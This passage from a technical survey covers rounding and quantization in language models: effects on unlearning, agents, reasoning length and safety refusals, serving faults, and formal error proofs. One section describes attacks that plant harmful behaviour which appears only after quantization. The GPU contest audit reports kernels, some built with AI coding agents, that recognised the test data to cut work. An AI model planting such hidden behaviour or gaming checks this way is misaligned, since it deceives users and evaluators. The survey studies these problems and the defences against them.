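Zhang and colleagues argue that the original and unlearned weights mostly round to the same 4-bit values. The 8-bit results fit this explanation, since the 8-bit step is sixteen times smaller. Unlearning had also damaged some of the knowledge that the models should have kept, and 4-bit quantization restored much of it, which fits the explanation too. The paper says that a weight must change by more than a whole step to round to a different value. This is too strict, because a small change is enough if the weight is near a midpoint between two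 4-bit values, though few weights are that close to a midpoint.

Unlearning by plain gradient ascent, with nothing to protect other abilities, resisted quantization, but it also reduced to zero the model's score on the knowledge it should have kept.

The proposed repair, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to forget. Combined with the third method in the table, it lowered the 4-bit model's score on the novels from 66.0 to zero, but also lowered its score on knowledge it was meant to keep from 53.2 to 43.2. With another method, SURE cut accuracy on a truthfulness test from 35.1 percent to 0.2 percent. The results depended heavily on the settings.

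Later work has done better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit scores of 0.9 for text from the novels and 5.8 for the news articles, both lower than the scores of 4-bit models retrained without the material. Knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points after quantization but stayed below the retrained model's level.

### Accuracy that hides a change in behaviour

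Quantization usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models. Over seven academic tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 74.1 in BF16, 73.6 in FP8 and 73.1 with 4-bit weights, while the 405-billion-parameter model averaged 86.8, 86.9 and 86.8. The quantization method can matter as much as the number of bits. On one set of programming problems, the smaller model solved 67.3 percent in BF16, 67.1 percent with 4-bit GPTQ and 63.0 percent with 4-bit AWQ.

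More recent measurements are similar. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* found that 8-bit formats lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by at most 0.77 points. 4-bit weights lowered them by 0.43 to 1.43 points, and lowered scores on school maths problems by up to about 4 points. A small average loss can still include large losses on some inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so a text with a large error under one method is likely to have a large error under the others.

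Quantizing an agent, a model that works through tasks by calling tools, can change its behaviour a great deal while its score stays about the same. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran Gemma-4-31B as a customer service agent for a telephone company. It completed 66.7 percent of tasks in BF16 and 65.4 percent with 4-bit weights, a difference smaller than the 1.5-point variation between repeated runs. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent.

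Nearly all of these wrong names had already appeared in the BF16 runs. The score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the formats grew to 16.7 points. This combination of model and task type was the worst of ten, and errors rose significantly in only one other. 8-bit weights caused no significant increase in telecom errors.

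Quantization can also change how coding agents solve problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in four coding models after 4-bit quantization. With AWQ, however, the number of problems the smallest model solved without running any code fell from 17 to none, while the number it solved after running code rose from 10 to 25.

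Reasoning models tend to write more after quantization. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that heavily quantized models often reach a correct intermediate answer but go on to give a wrong one. Quantization changed the probabilities of words that signal hesitation or a new approach far more than those of mathematical tokens. Lowering the logits of 50 such words shortened the reasoning of quantized models by 12 to 23 percent and that of BF16 models by 6 to 10 percent, so quantization seems to strengthen an existing tendency. According to *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), the extra tokens can cancel out the time that quantization saves.

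### Refusals and the particular rounding error

Studies disagree about how quantization affects chat models' training to refuse harmful requests. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it tested made models less safe. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found little harm. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models, and 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest, where the rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

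Quantization's effect on safety can also depend on the method and the model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists judged answers by Llama 3.1 8B to 1,067 difficult questions. They rated 7.4 percent of the answers unsafe when the model ran in 16 bits, 7.8 percent with a 4-bit method called QUIK, and 13.5 percent with a 2-bit method. On Mistral 7B, judged by a language model, QUIK was the least safe of the three 4-bit methods, while AWQ was close to the original in safety.

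In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer could skip safety tests if quantization had not lowered the quality of a model's text. He tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. A quantized copy of a model counted as a hidden danger if its quality fell by at most 2 points and its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. The formats whose names begin with Q are common on personal computers, and the digit after the Q is roughly the number of bits.

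| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

For the last column, a language model judged what counted as a refusal. The largest drop on the measure that defines a hidden danger was 68 points, in a GPTQ build of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

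*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested the possibility that refusal is fragile and any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would weaken it. The tests used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0 percent of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) before ordinary 4-bit quantization and 34.8 percent after it. The quantized model also refused more harmless requests in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, with the share of harmful continuations rising from 18.0 to 24.2 percent when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

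If W is a weight matrix and E its rounding error, the quantized model computes with W + E. Kaya also ran the models with the error reversed (W − E), with the entries of E shuffled, and with random noise of the same size in place of E. For Llama, the six shuffled and random versions lowered compliance by an average of only 1.1 points. The reversed error raised it by 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant on its own. Half of the real error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the drop.

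This suggests that the direction of the change depends on the particular errors and not only on their size. The evidence is less clean for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B, because the three shuffled versions averaged almost half of the real drop. But such a dependence would help explain why studies disagree, since each quantization program produces a different E. Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points fewer harmful requests, while Kaya's showed no significant shift. The two studies used different software and different prompts, so the build may not be the only reason.

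Individual answers are a poor guide to how quantization changes a model's overall behaviour. Kaya's 8-bit builds reproduced only 7 to 35 percent of the BF16 replies token for token, and the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. But these changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by about a percentage point at most.

Servers may also quantize the key-value cache. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text worsened by only 3 percent. With vLLM's E5M2 cache, which keeps two fraction bits, 30.3 percent of one Qwen model's verdicts flipped under their measure, about 150 times the figure for a simulated 8-bit format with evenly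 spaced values. Their audit takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and selects a fix for each model, such as extra precision in certain layers. These fixes recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals and used at most 7 percent more memory.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it, as Egashira and colleagues showed in earlier work cited by both Kaya and Kadadekar. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* reports a version in which the harmful behaviour survives later fine-tuning, while the full-precision model stays useful and safe. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built so that their behaviour depends on the precision or order of floating-point operations.

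A safety test of the published full-precision model therefore provides little evidence about a 4-bit copy, even if the user makes the copy with trusted software. The basic defence is to test the exact build that will run, with the same software and cache format. Kaya recommends comparing it with the original on the same prompts, and including an 8-bit build to show how many answers change by chance. *Q-resafe* retrains the quantized model to restore its safety behaviour. Kadadekar proposes a screen that needs less computation than full safety testing and measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It flagged all ten of the worst builds for full testing and cleared 23 of the other 35, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same builds and warns that other software would need new settings. None of these tests covers untried prompts, which matters more when someone has hidden the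 unsafe behaviour on purpose.

### The 2025 faults in Claude

A served model can also differ from the tested one because of the software around it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. A faulty configuration on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic does not attribute either fault to rounding.

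Rounding did play a part in the history of the remaining fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32, the native precision of the chips' vector processors, to make them faster. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then ran at different precisions and disagreed.

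Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.5012, which BF16 rounds to 0.5. If one operation finds the maximum in FP32 and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the second discards the most probable token, because 0.5 is less than 0.5012.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a rounding problem that had caused dropped tokens in 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix that problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug. The bug affected approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens. The operation should make mistakes only among the least probable of these, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results, causing the model to produce wrong tokens. Whether it failed could depend on whether debugging tools were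 running. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers.

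Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the sampling calculations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Checking companies that host open models

Anyone can host a model with public weights, and the developer does not control the host's number format, kernels or settings. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found "significant differences" between hosts in how well Kimi K2 called tools, and released the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to measure them. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with a record from Moonshot AI's own service. It checks whether the model calls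 a tool at the same points and whether each call follows the required format. Moonshot AI ran a November 2025 round at a temperature of 1.0, at which even a host running the model correctly would not give identical replies, so hosts have to be compared by their rates over many prompts.

A poor result does not show that a host has quantized the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Kimi K2's official results on vLLM and recommends versions of the model with corrected chat templates, the files that arrange messages into a prompt. Pape and colleagues had earlier compared serving programs and traced most of the largest score difference to hidden settings.

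Moonshot AI later added longer tests, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They include competition maths problems, whose long answers expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss, and a test in which the model works as a coding agent. The company also planned to rank hosts publicly and give them early access to new models, so that they could check their systems before users arrived. These tests compare only behaviour, so proving which weights a host ran requires other methods.

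Developers can also reduce the damage before a host receives the model. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* describes how Moonshot AI trained a later model with low-precision arithmetic while keeping a full-precision copy of the weights. Because this training accounts for rounding, the quantized model stays closer to the one the developer tested.

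## Proving error bounds and checking the proofs by computer

A proved error bound also covers inputs that nobody has tested, but proofs on paper often leave some of their assumptions vague. A proof assistant requires every assumption to be stated, and even a theorem about an expression with three roundings needs several assumptions.

### Three roundings on paper and in a proof assistant

Suppose a program computes ab + cd from four stored numbers. Under the standard model, each operation multiplies its exact result by a factor 1 + e, with |e| ≤ u. The two multiplications return ab(1 + e₁) and cd(1 + e₂), and the addition returns

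[ab(1 + e₁) + cd(1 + e₂)](1 + e₃).

Subtracting the exact value leaves an error of

ab(e₁ + e₃ + e₁e₃) + cd(e₂ + e₃ + e₂e₃).

Each bracket is at most 2u + u² in size, so

|computed − exact| ≤ (2u + u²)(|ab| + |cd|).

The pen-and-paper proof ends here, assuming that nothing overflows or underflows. A theorem about actual FP16 numbers also has to deal with inputs that cause overflow or underflow.

Underflow needs an extra term in the bound. The smallest positive FP16 number is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If all four inputs are about 0.0001, each product is about 10⁻⁸ and rounds to zero. The program then returns 0, a relative error of 100 percent, where the formula allows about 0.1 percent. Murray, whose proofs about neural networks run in the proof assistant Rocq, uses a version of the standard model that adds an absolute error to each multiplication:

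fl(ab) = ab(1 + e) + h,

where |h| is at most half the smallest positive number in the format. Addition needs no such term, because a sum of two FP16 numbers that lands in the subnormal range is always exact. The two extra errors pass through the final addition, so the bound becomes

|computed − exact| ≤ (2u + u²)(|ab| + |cd|) + (1 + u) × 2⁻²⁴.

The theorem must assume that overflow does not occur, because no finite error term can describe infinity. With a = b = d = 300 and c = −300, the exact answer is 0, but in FP16 the products overflow to plus and minus infinity and their sum is NaN. The theorem can assume that the result is finite, which a program can check only after running, or it can assume a limit on the inputs. If no input exceeds 180 in magnitude, no product exceeds 32,400 and the sum cannot exceed 64,800, below FP16's maximum of 65,504.

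A theorem that omits this assumption can be misleading. A proof assistant needs a rule that gives every bit pattern a real value, and *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a floating-point library for the proof assistant Lean, gives infinities and NaN the value 0. In the example above, the NaN would count as 0, which is also the exact answer, so the error would appear to be zero. The library's theorems about real values therefore require finite inputs and results.

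The theorem must also describe the operations that the program performs. Many chips can fuse a multiplication with the addition that follows it and round only once. In a 24-bit format with 16 significant bits, George and colleagues compute ax + b for a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The fused operation returns the exact answer, −2⁻¹⁸, while separate operations return 0. Both are legitimate ways to compute ax + b, but a theorem about the exact bits produced by one does not apply to the other.

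Floating-point subtraction is exact when the two numbers are close enough, but FloatLib's proof of this familiar theorem depends on subnormal numbers. In software that flushes subnormal numbers to zero, subtracting 2⁻¹²⁶ from 1.5 × 2⁻¹²⁶ in FP32 gives 0 instead of 2⁻¹²⁷.

### Tools that derive a bound automatically

For short programs, software can produce such a proof. In a survey of existing tools, Fountoulakis and colleagues describe four that bound a program's rounding error. The user supplies a formula or short program and a range for each input. The tool returns an upper bound on the error for all inputs in those ranges, along with a certificate that a separate program can check. The checker would reject a faulty certificate, so users don't have to trust the tool itself.

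| Tool | What it does | What checks the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Gappa | Combines interval arithmetic, rewriting and error analysis for expressions that mix exact and rounded operations | Rocq |
| FPTaylor | Expands the result as a function of its rounding errors; handles subnormal numbers, functions such as exp, and several formats in one formula | The proof assistant HOL Light |
| Daisy | Analyses programs that mix formats and searches for equivalent formulas with smaller bounds | FloVer, a checker that its developers verified in two proof assistants |
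| PRECiSA | Covers programs in which rounding can change which branch of an if-statement runs; analyses function calls separately | The proof assistant PVS |

For ab + cd, a method like FPTaylor's keeps only the terms that are linear in the rounding errors, e₁ab + e₂cd + e₃(ab + cd), and bounds the much smaller remaining terms separately. The linear part is at most

u(|ab| + |cd| + |ab + cd|).

Suppose a, b and d lie between 1 and 2, and c lies between −2 and −1. Interval arithmetic bounds each piece separately, with at most 4 each for |ab| and |cd| and at most 3 for |ab + cd|, for a total of 11u. But the pieces cannot all be that large at once, because ab + cd is 0 when ab = 4 and cd = −4. Maximizing the whole expression gives the tool's bound of 8u, which is half the roughly 16u from the hand-derived formula.

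These tools handle code without loops, or with loops that run a fixed number of times, which they write out in full. A dot product with 4,096 terms, written out, has 8,192 inputs and 8,191 rounded operations, each with its own unknown error. This computes only one entry of a matrix product, and multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about two billion operations. Maximizing an expression of that size is infeasible in practice. A bound for 4,096 terms would also not cover 4,097, and a solver that repeats a step until its answer is good enough has no fixed number of steps to write out.

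A person can use induction to prove the bound for every length without writing out the loop. The proof shows that if the total of k numbers meets the bound for k, then the total of k + 1 numbers meets the bound for k + 1. The difficult part is finding a statement that remains true after every pass through the loop. Proof libraries collect such statements so that people can reuse them without proving them again.

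### Libraries for Rocq

Most floating-point proofs in Rocq build on Flocq, a library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond. It describes a number format by a base and a rule that gives the gap between neighbouring numbers at each size. In BF16, which has eight significant bits, neighbouring numbers between 2ᵏ⁻¹ and 2ᵏ are 2ᵏ⁻⁸ apart, so those between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. To round a number, Flocq divides it by the gap, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by the gap. Rounding to nearest therefore changes a number by at most half a gap, and one proof of this covers FP32, BF16 and decimal formats.

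VCFloat automates much of the remaining work for particular expressions. Its second version also accepts user-defined number formats and operations, and its bounds can be used in proofs about C programs. LAProof contains proofs of error bounds for dot products, matrix-vector products and matrix products of any size, with underflow included. Its developers used VCFloat and a C verification system to connect the bound for sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, to a C program. The same group verified the Jacobi method, which solves linear equations by repeating a step until a stopping test succeeds. Their verification includes the stopping test and a check for overflow.

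Murray built his theory of rounding in neural networks on LAProof. His proofs assume a few standard facts about spectral norms as axioms, which Rocq accepts without proof. The separate Python program that applies the theory to a network has not been proved correct.

### Libraries for Lean

Lean's main library, Mathlib, has about 182,000 theorems and lemmas. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched it by keyword in October 2026 and found 13 about finite precision, conditioning, stability or the convergence of numerical methods. All 13 are in two files, one containing an experimental model of floating-point arithmetic and the other bounding the error of a rule for approximating integrals. Of 7,091 problems in four common Lean benchmarks, one concerns a numerical method, and it uses exact arithmetic. Other proof assistants also have little in this area. Numerical methods account for 12 of 1,040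 entries in the archive for Isabelle and 19 of 593 packages for Rocq.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, since AI systems formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups in Lean the same autumn. Several groups started to fill the gap in 2026. Fountoulakis and colleagues direct AI agents that are building VSCL, whose theorems about algorithms assume the standard model. By November 9 it contained 1.7 million lines of Lean and about 48,000 theorems and lemmas. Its bound for matrix multiplication uses the one for matrix-vector products, which uses the dot-product bound, which uses the analysis of a sum.

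To test whether such a library saves work, the team took 60 statements from 54 research papers and had a coding agent prove each one three times with VSCL and three times without it. All 360 attempts succeeded. When the library already held at least two substantial results that a proof needed, it cut the agent's time by 62 percent. When it held none, searching it made the agent about 3 percent slower.

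FloatLib verifies individual operations. Each format has a slow reference definition of operations such as addition and multiplication, which computes the exact result and then rounds it. Faster programs come with a proof that they return the same bits as the reference for every input, including infinities and NaN. For an operation on two 8-bit numbers, the fast version can be a table of all 65,536 results, each proved correct. One FP32 addition still takes 139 nanoseconds, compared with 23 for SoftFloat, an unverified C library, and a GPU core would be far faster than either. George and colleagues prove results only for software arithmetic, not for a chip's own instructions, and they assume that Lean's compiler is correct.

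A comparison of FloatLib's reference definitions with more than 102 million test cases from TestFloat, a standard test program, also found no differences. A comparison with SoftPosit, a C library for an alternative number format called posits, found seven disagreements. The FloatLib paper traces all seven to faults in SoftPosit. In one, the code discarded the information that a result lay slightly above a midpoint, and so rounded it as a tie.

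Another Lean library, published by M. A. Tunnell in September 2026, proves bounds for sums and dot products in the actual FP32 and FP64 formats. For some of these, it can also certify that every input in a given range stays within the limits the bound requires. VSCL's theorems still lack this kind of evidence.

### P3109 and formats with one bit of precision

The planned P3109 standard for machine-learning formats departs from IEEE 754 in ways that break many existing proofs. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) presents a formal model of the draft in Lean. Four parameters define a P3109 format: its total number of bits, its precision, whether it has negative numbers and whether it has infinities. A format may be as small as three bits. Every format has only one zero and one NaN, which frees bit patterns for ordinary numbers.

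When a result is too large, a P3109 operation can return either infinity or the largest finite number, which is called saturation. Besides the usual rounding rules, the standard offers three variants of stochastic rounding, the fastest of which can be biased.

At the lowest precision, one bit, a format contains only zero and powers of two. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last significant bit is zero, but it doesn't work here because every nonzero number has a 1 there. P3109 instead picks the neighbour whose exponent is even. Most earlier proofs assume a reasonably large precision, so their results had to be rechecked. One established theorem that fails is about ExtractScalar, an algorithm that splits a number into a leading part and a remainder. With one bit of precision, the leading part can be larger than the theorem allows.

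Chang and colleagues also proved a new property of FastTwoSum, an algorithm that recovers the rounding error of an addition. It computes s = a + b, then z = s − a, then t = b − z, rounding each time. On a machine with three decimal digits, 1000 + 4 gives s = 1000, z = 0 and t = 4, which is the amount lost to rounding. The new property is that when the first addition saturates, t is exactly the amount cut off, whatever the rounding rule. If the largest representable number is 448, for example, 448 + 64 gives s = 448 instead of 512, and t = 64.

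Writing the model exposed several errors in the draft standard, which the working group has since corrected. But the draft keeps changing, which makes it awkward to prove things about. FLoPS follows version 3.2.1, FloatLib follows version 4.0.3, and the group released version 4.1 in July 2026. FloatLib's comparison with FLoPS covered three formats with ordinary rounding and no saturation, and the two libraries agreed on all 529,152 results.

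### TorchLean's two meanings for one network

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap, between the network that someone analyses and the one that runs. Developers usually write a model in PyTorch and export it to another file format for analysis, and the export can change its behaviour. In TorchLean, the model is a Lean program, and the same definition is used both to run it and to prove theorems about it. The definition can be used with different kinds of numbers, so it describes the ideal network when given exact real numbers and produces bounds on the outputs when given ranges.

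Two further choices concern FP32. The first, IEEE32Exec, defines FP32 arithmetic bit by bit, including signed zeros, subnormals, infinities and NaN. Lean can run a network this way. The second works with real numbers and rounds after every operation. For a neuron that computes wx + b, it gives

round(round(w × x) + b).

Theorems are much easier to prove about this second version, because the usual rules of algebra hold for real numbers and the error of each rounding has a known limit. TorchLean includes results that combine these limits across a whole network.

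George and colleagues proved in Lean that the two versions agree as long as nothing overflows and no infinity or NaN appears. For the basic operations, decoding the bits that IEEE32Exec returns gives the same real number as computing the exact result and rounding it. The proof extends to whole expressions. An error bound for the version that rounds exact results therefore also holds for IEEE32Exec, provided that the run stays finite.

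Nobody has proved that a physical chip agrees with IEEE32Exec. Lean can call NVIDIA's library to compute a matrix product, but the library's code is outside the proof system. For each such call, TorchLean explicitly states the conditions under which the kernel should match the definition, including the number format, memory layout and reduction order. If only tests support the match, TorchLean records it as an assumption.

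Running everything in IEEE32Exec avoids this assumption but is very slow. In one experiment with a small neural controller, a search step that took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Formal models of GPU arithmetic

Applying a theorem to a GPU requires knowing how the GPU does arithmetic. NVIDIA's documentation for the instruction that runs its matrix circuits, the tensor cores, lists the order of addition, the rounding and the treatment of subnormal inputs as unspecified. In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) built formal models of the tensor cores in three generations of chips (Volta, Turing and Ampere).

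They used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. For each open question, such as whether the chip accumulates in FP16 or FP32, they wrote the possible answers as formulas and used the solver to find inputs on which the formulas give different results. Running those inputs on the chip shows which answer is correct. Earlier researchers had designed such inputs by hand and had to start over when the hardware changed. For example, Ampere's tensor cores multiply 8 × 8 matrices, while those of the two earlier generations multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

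Earlier tests had suggested that tensor cores round each partial sum towards zero, but the models showed that they truncate, which is slightly different. To add two numbers, a chip first shifts the smaller one so that the digits line up, and truncation cuts off the shifted number's extra digits before the addition. Suppose a machine with three decimal digits subtracts 0.00001 from 1.00. Rounding the exact result, 0.99999, towards zero gives 0.999. With truncation, the machine subtracts 0.00 and returns 1.00, which is further from zero than the exact result.

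On a machine that truncates like this, the standard model can fail. If the machine subtracts 0.999 from 1.00, it first cuts 0.999 to 0.99 and returns 0.01, ten times the correct 0.001. A bound proved for rounding to nearest needs a new proof for such hardware.

Valpey and colleagues also used the models to compare two published methods that get nearly FP32 accuracy from FP16 tensor cores by splitting the numbers into parts. The solver found inputs for which the slower method, which was supposed to be more accurate, is less accurate. The models cover FP16 inputs on chips up to the Ampere generation. They do not cover BF16, or the H100 and later chips that run most current neural networks.

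A kernel's order of addition is often undocumented too, because vendor libraries are closed-source. A tool called FPRev recovers the order by running the kernel on carefully chosen inputs. Suppose a kernel adds four numbers in FP32, and the inputs are 2³⁰, 1, −2³⁰ and 1. Neighbouring FP32 numbers near 2³⁰ are at least 64 apart, so adding 1 to ±2³⁰ changes nothing. A kernel that adds from left to right loses the first 1, cancels the large numbers, adds the last 1 and returns 1. A kernel that adds in pairs loses both 1s and returns 0. Moving the large numbers to other positions and counting the lost 1s each time eventually reveals the whole order, and a bound can then use the number of additions that each term goes through.

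According to *CertiSum* (2026), kernels that each add in a fixed order are repeatable but can still give different results from one another. Any kernel that keeps every digit of the running total and rounds once at the end returns the same bits whatever order it uses, because a sum has only one correctly rounded value. FloatLib contains a checked theorem of this kind for n-bit posits, which shows that a register of 16n bits can sum up to about two billion products in any order without error. The theorem does not apply to NVIDIA's tensor cores, which accumulate in FP32.

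### The audit of the GPU contest

Fountoulakis and colleagues' audit of GPU MODE's contest shows why bounds are attractive despite all this work. The fastest QR kernel passed all 34 of the contest's test cases but failed 155 of the audit's 1,050, while NVIDIA's routine failed none. The audit's cases combined seven matrix shapes the contest used for scoring with ten families of matrix, five difficulty settings and three random seeds, so none was unusual by the contest's standards.

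A QR kernel splits a matrix A into Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and R, whose entries below the diagonal are zero. The contest's checker tested whether the factors reproduce A and whether the columns of Q are close enough to perpendicular. The winner failed in nine of the ten families. For matrices of three sizes with linearly dependent columns, it always returned infinities or NaN. The runner-up's 46 failures all came from two families. The fourth-placed kernel could fall back on a standard routine. Every output identified as coming from that routine passed, while the kernel's own fast methods failed three times.

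Some of the speed came from recognizing the test data. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, one submission checked four matrices in the batch and, if they matched the generator's method for producing nearly dependent columns, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

At least two participants had built their kernels with AI coding agents, and both said that QR was new to them. One made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. The team also audited three other contests. Across all four, 18 of the 20 leading entries failed on new inputs. NVIDIA's routine also failed the checker on 38 inputs in the eigenvalue contest, and the team left those inputs out of the comparison.

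### Whether the theorem is the right one

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people or AI agents have to judge whether that statement matches the intended claim. In September 2026, a project formalizing results in combinatorics rejected an AI agent's contribution because its formal statements left out a condition of the original theorem.

The procedure for VSCL is meant to catch such errors before anyone writes a proof. One agent writes the formal statement, and others check separately whether it implies the source's claim and whether the claim implies it. In more thorough reviews, an agent that has not read the source translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the two. Once a statement passes, the proving agent may not change it. Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that these reviews are judgments and that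 separate reviewers can make the same mistake.

The process also finds errors in the sources. If a claim in a textbook is false, the agents must prove a counterexample and record a corrected version under a different name. While formalizing a survey of randomized algorithms, they found that the survey omitted a step required for one of its bounds.

A correct theorem can also prove less than its name suggests. TorchLean has a proof that FlashAttention, a memory-saving attention kernel, equals ordinary attention. TorchLean defines the kernel so that its tile sizes have no effect on the result, but on a real GPU, the way a kernel divides its sums changes the last bits. George and colleagues say plainly that the theorem does not verify any GPU code.

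### Whether the kernel meets the assumptions

VSCL's bounds apply only to kernel runs that fit the standard model, and the team has not yet connected its theorems to actual number formats. Compilers may also reorder or fuse operations, and the team has no method for showing that a compiled kernel carries out the algorithm a theorem describes.

One way around this is to check the answer instead of the program. Suppose a kernel solves 3x = 1 on a machine with three decimal digits and returns 0.333. Multiplying back gives 0.999, which misses 1 by 0.001, so the relative error of the answer is 0.001 regardless of how the kernel found it. For a system of linear equations Ax = b with a computed answer x̂, and an approximate inverse B of the matrix A, Fountoulakis and colleagues give the bound

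relative error ≤ cond(BA) × ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ / ‖Bb‖,

where cond is the condition number and the double bars measure the length of a vector. If B is a good inverse, cond(BA) is close to 1. Alan Turing used a similar check for computed inverses in 1948. The check must account for its own rounding errors, but it is much smaller than the kernel and the same check works for any kernel. It does not transfer easily to a language model, because a network's output is not the solution of an equation that one could test it against. For a network, the check would have to work on individual matrix products.

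### Whether the bound is tight enough to use

A valid bound may still be too loose to distinguish a good kernel from a bad one. The worst-case bound for a 4,096-term dot product in BF16 is an example. For single operations in FP32, Yao and colleagues measured errors 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds, so a kernel could be far less accurate than it should be and still satisfy the bound.

The tolerances in the GPU contest had this weakness too. The organizers let them grow in proportion to the matrix size n, as is standard. The factors had to reproduce A with a relative error of at most

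20 × n × 2⁻²³,

which is less than 0.01 percent for n = 32 but almost 1 percent for n = 4,096. To test the checker, the auditors rounded each input matrix to BF16, discarding 16 of its 24 significant bits, and then ran NVIDIA's routine. The checker rejected all 300 of these outputs for matrices of sizes 32 and 176. For the three largest sizes, from 1,024 to 4,096, it rejected only 49 of 450. At size 4,096 the tolerance is 2.5 times BF16's unit roundoff, so even a complete proof that a kernel meets it would not rule out a kernel that throws away two thirds of the digits.

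Tighter bounds need more information about the inputs or the errors. The next priorities for VSCL include bounds that depend on how a kernel groups its additions, on limits to the size of the entries, and on probabilistic models that replace n with its square root. Each bound is smaller but requires showing that the kernel meets another assumption.

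## Why a network proved robust can still be fooled

An error bound for a kernel limits how wrong a matrix product can be, but some developers also want a proof about how a whole network behaves. Researchers have studied image classifiers most, because a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer. They call the altered image an adversarial example. Proofs that no adversarial example exists near a given image usually assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can make their conclusions false for the network that runs.

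### What a robustness proof promises

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. It is robust at an input x with radius ε if

for every input x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, the classifier gives x′ the same class as x.

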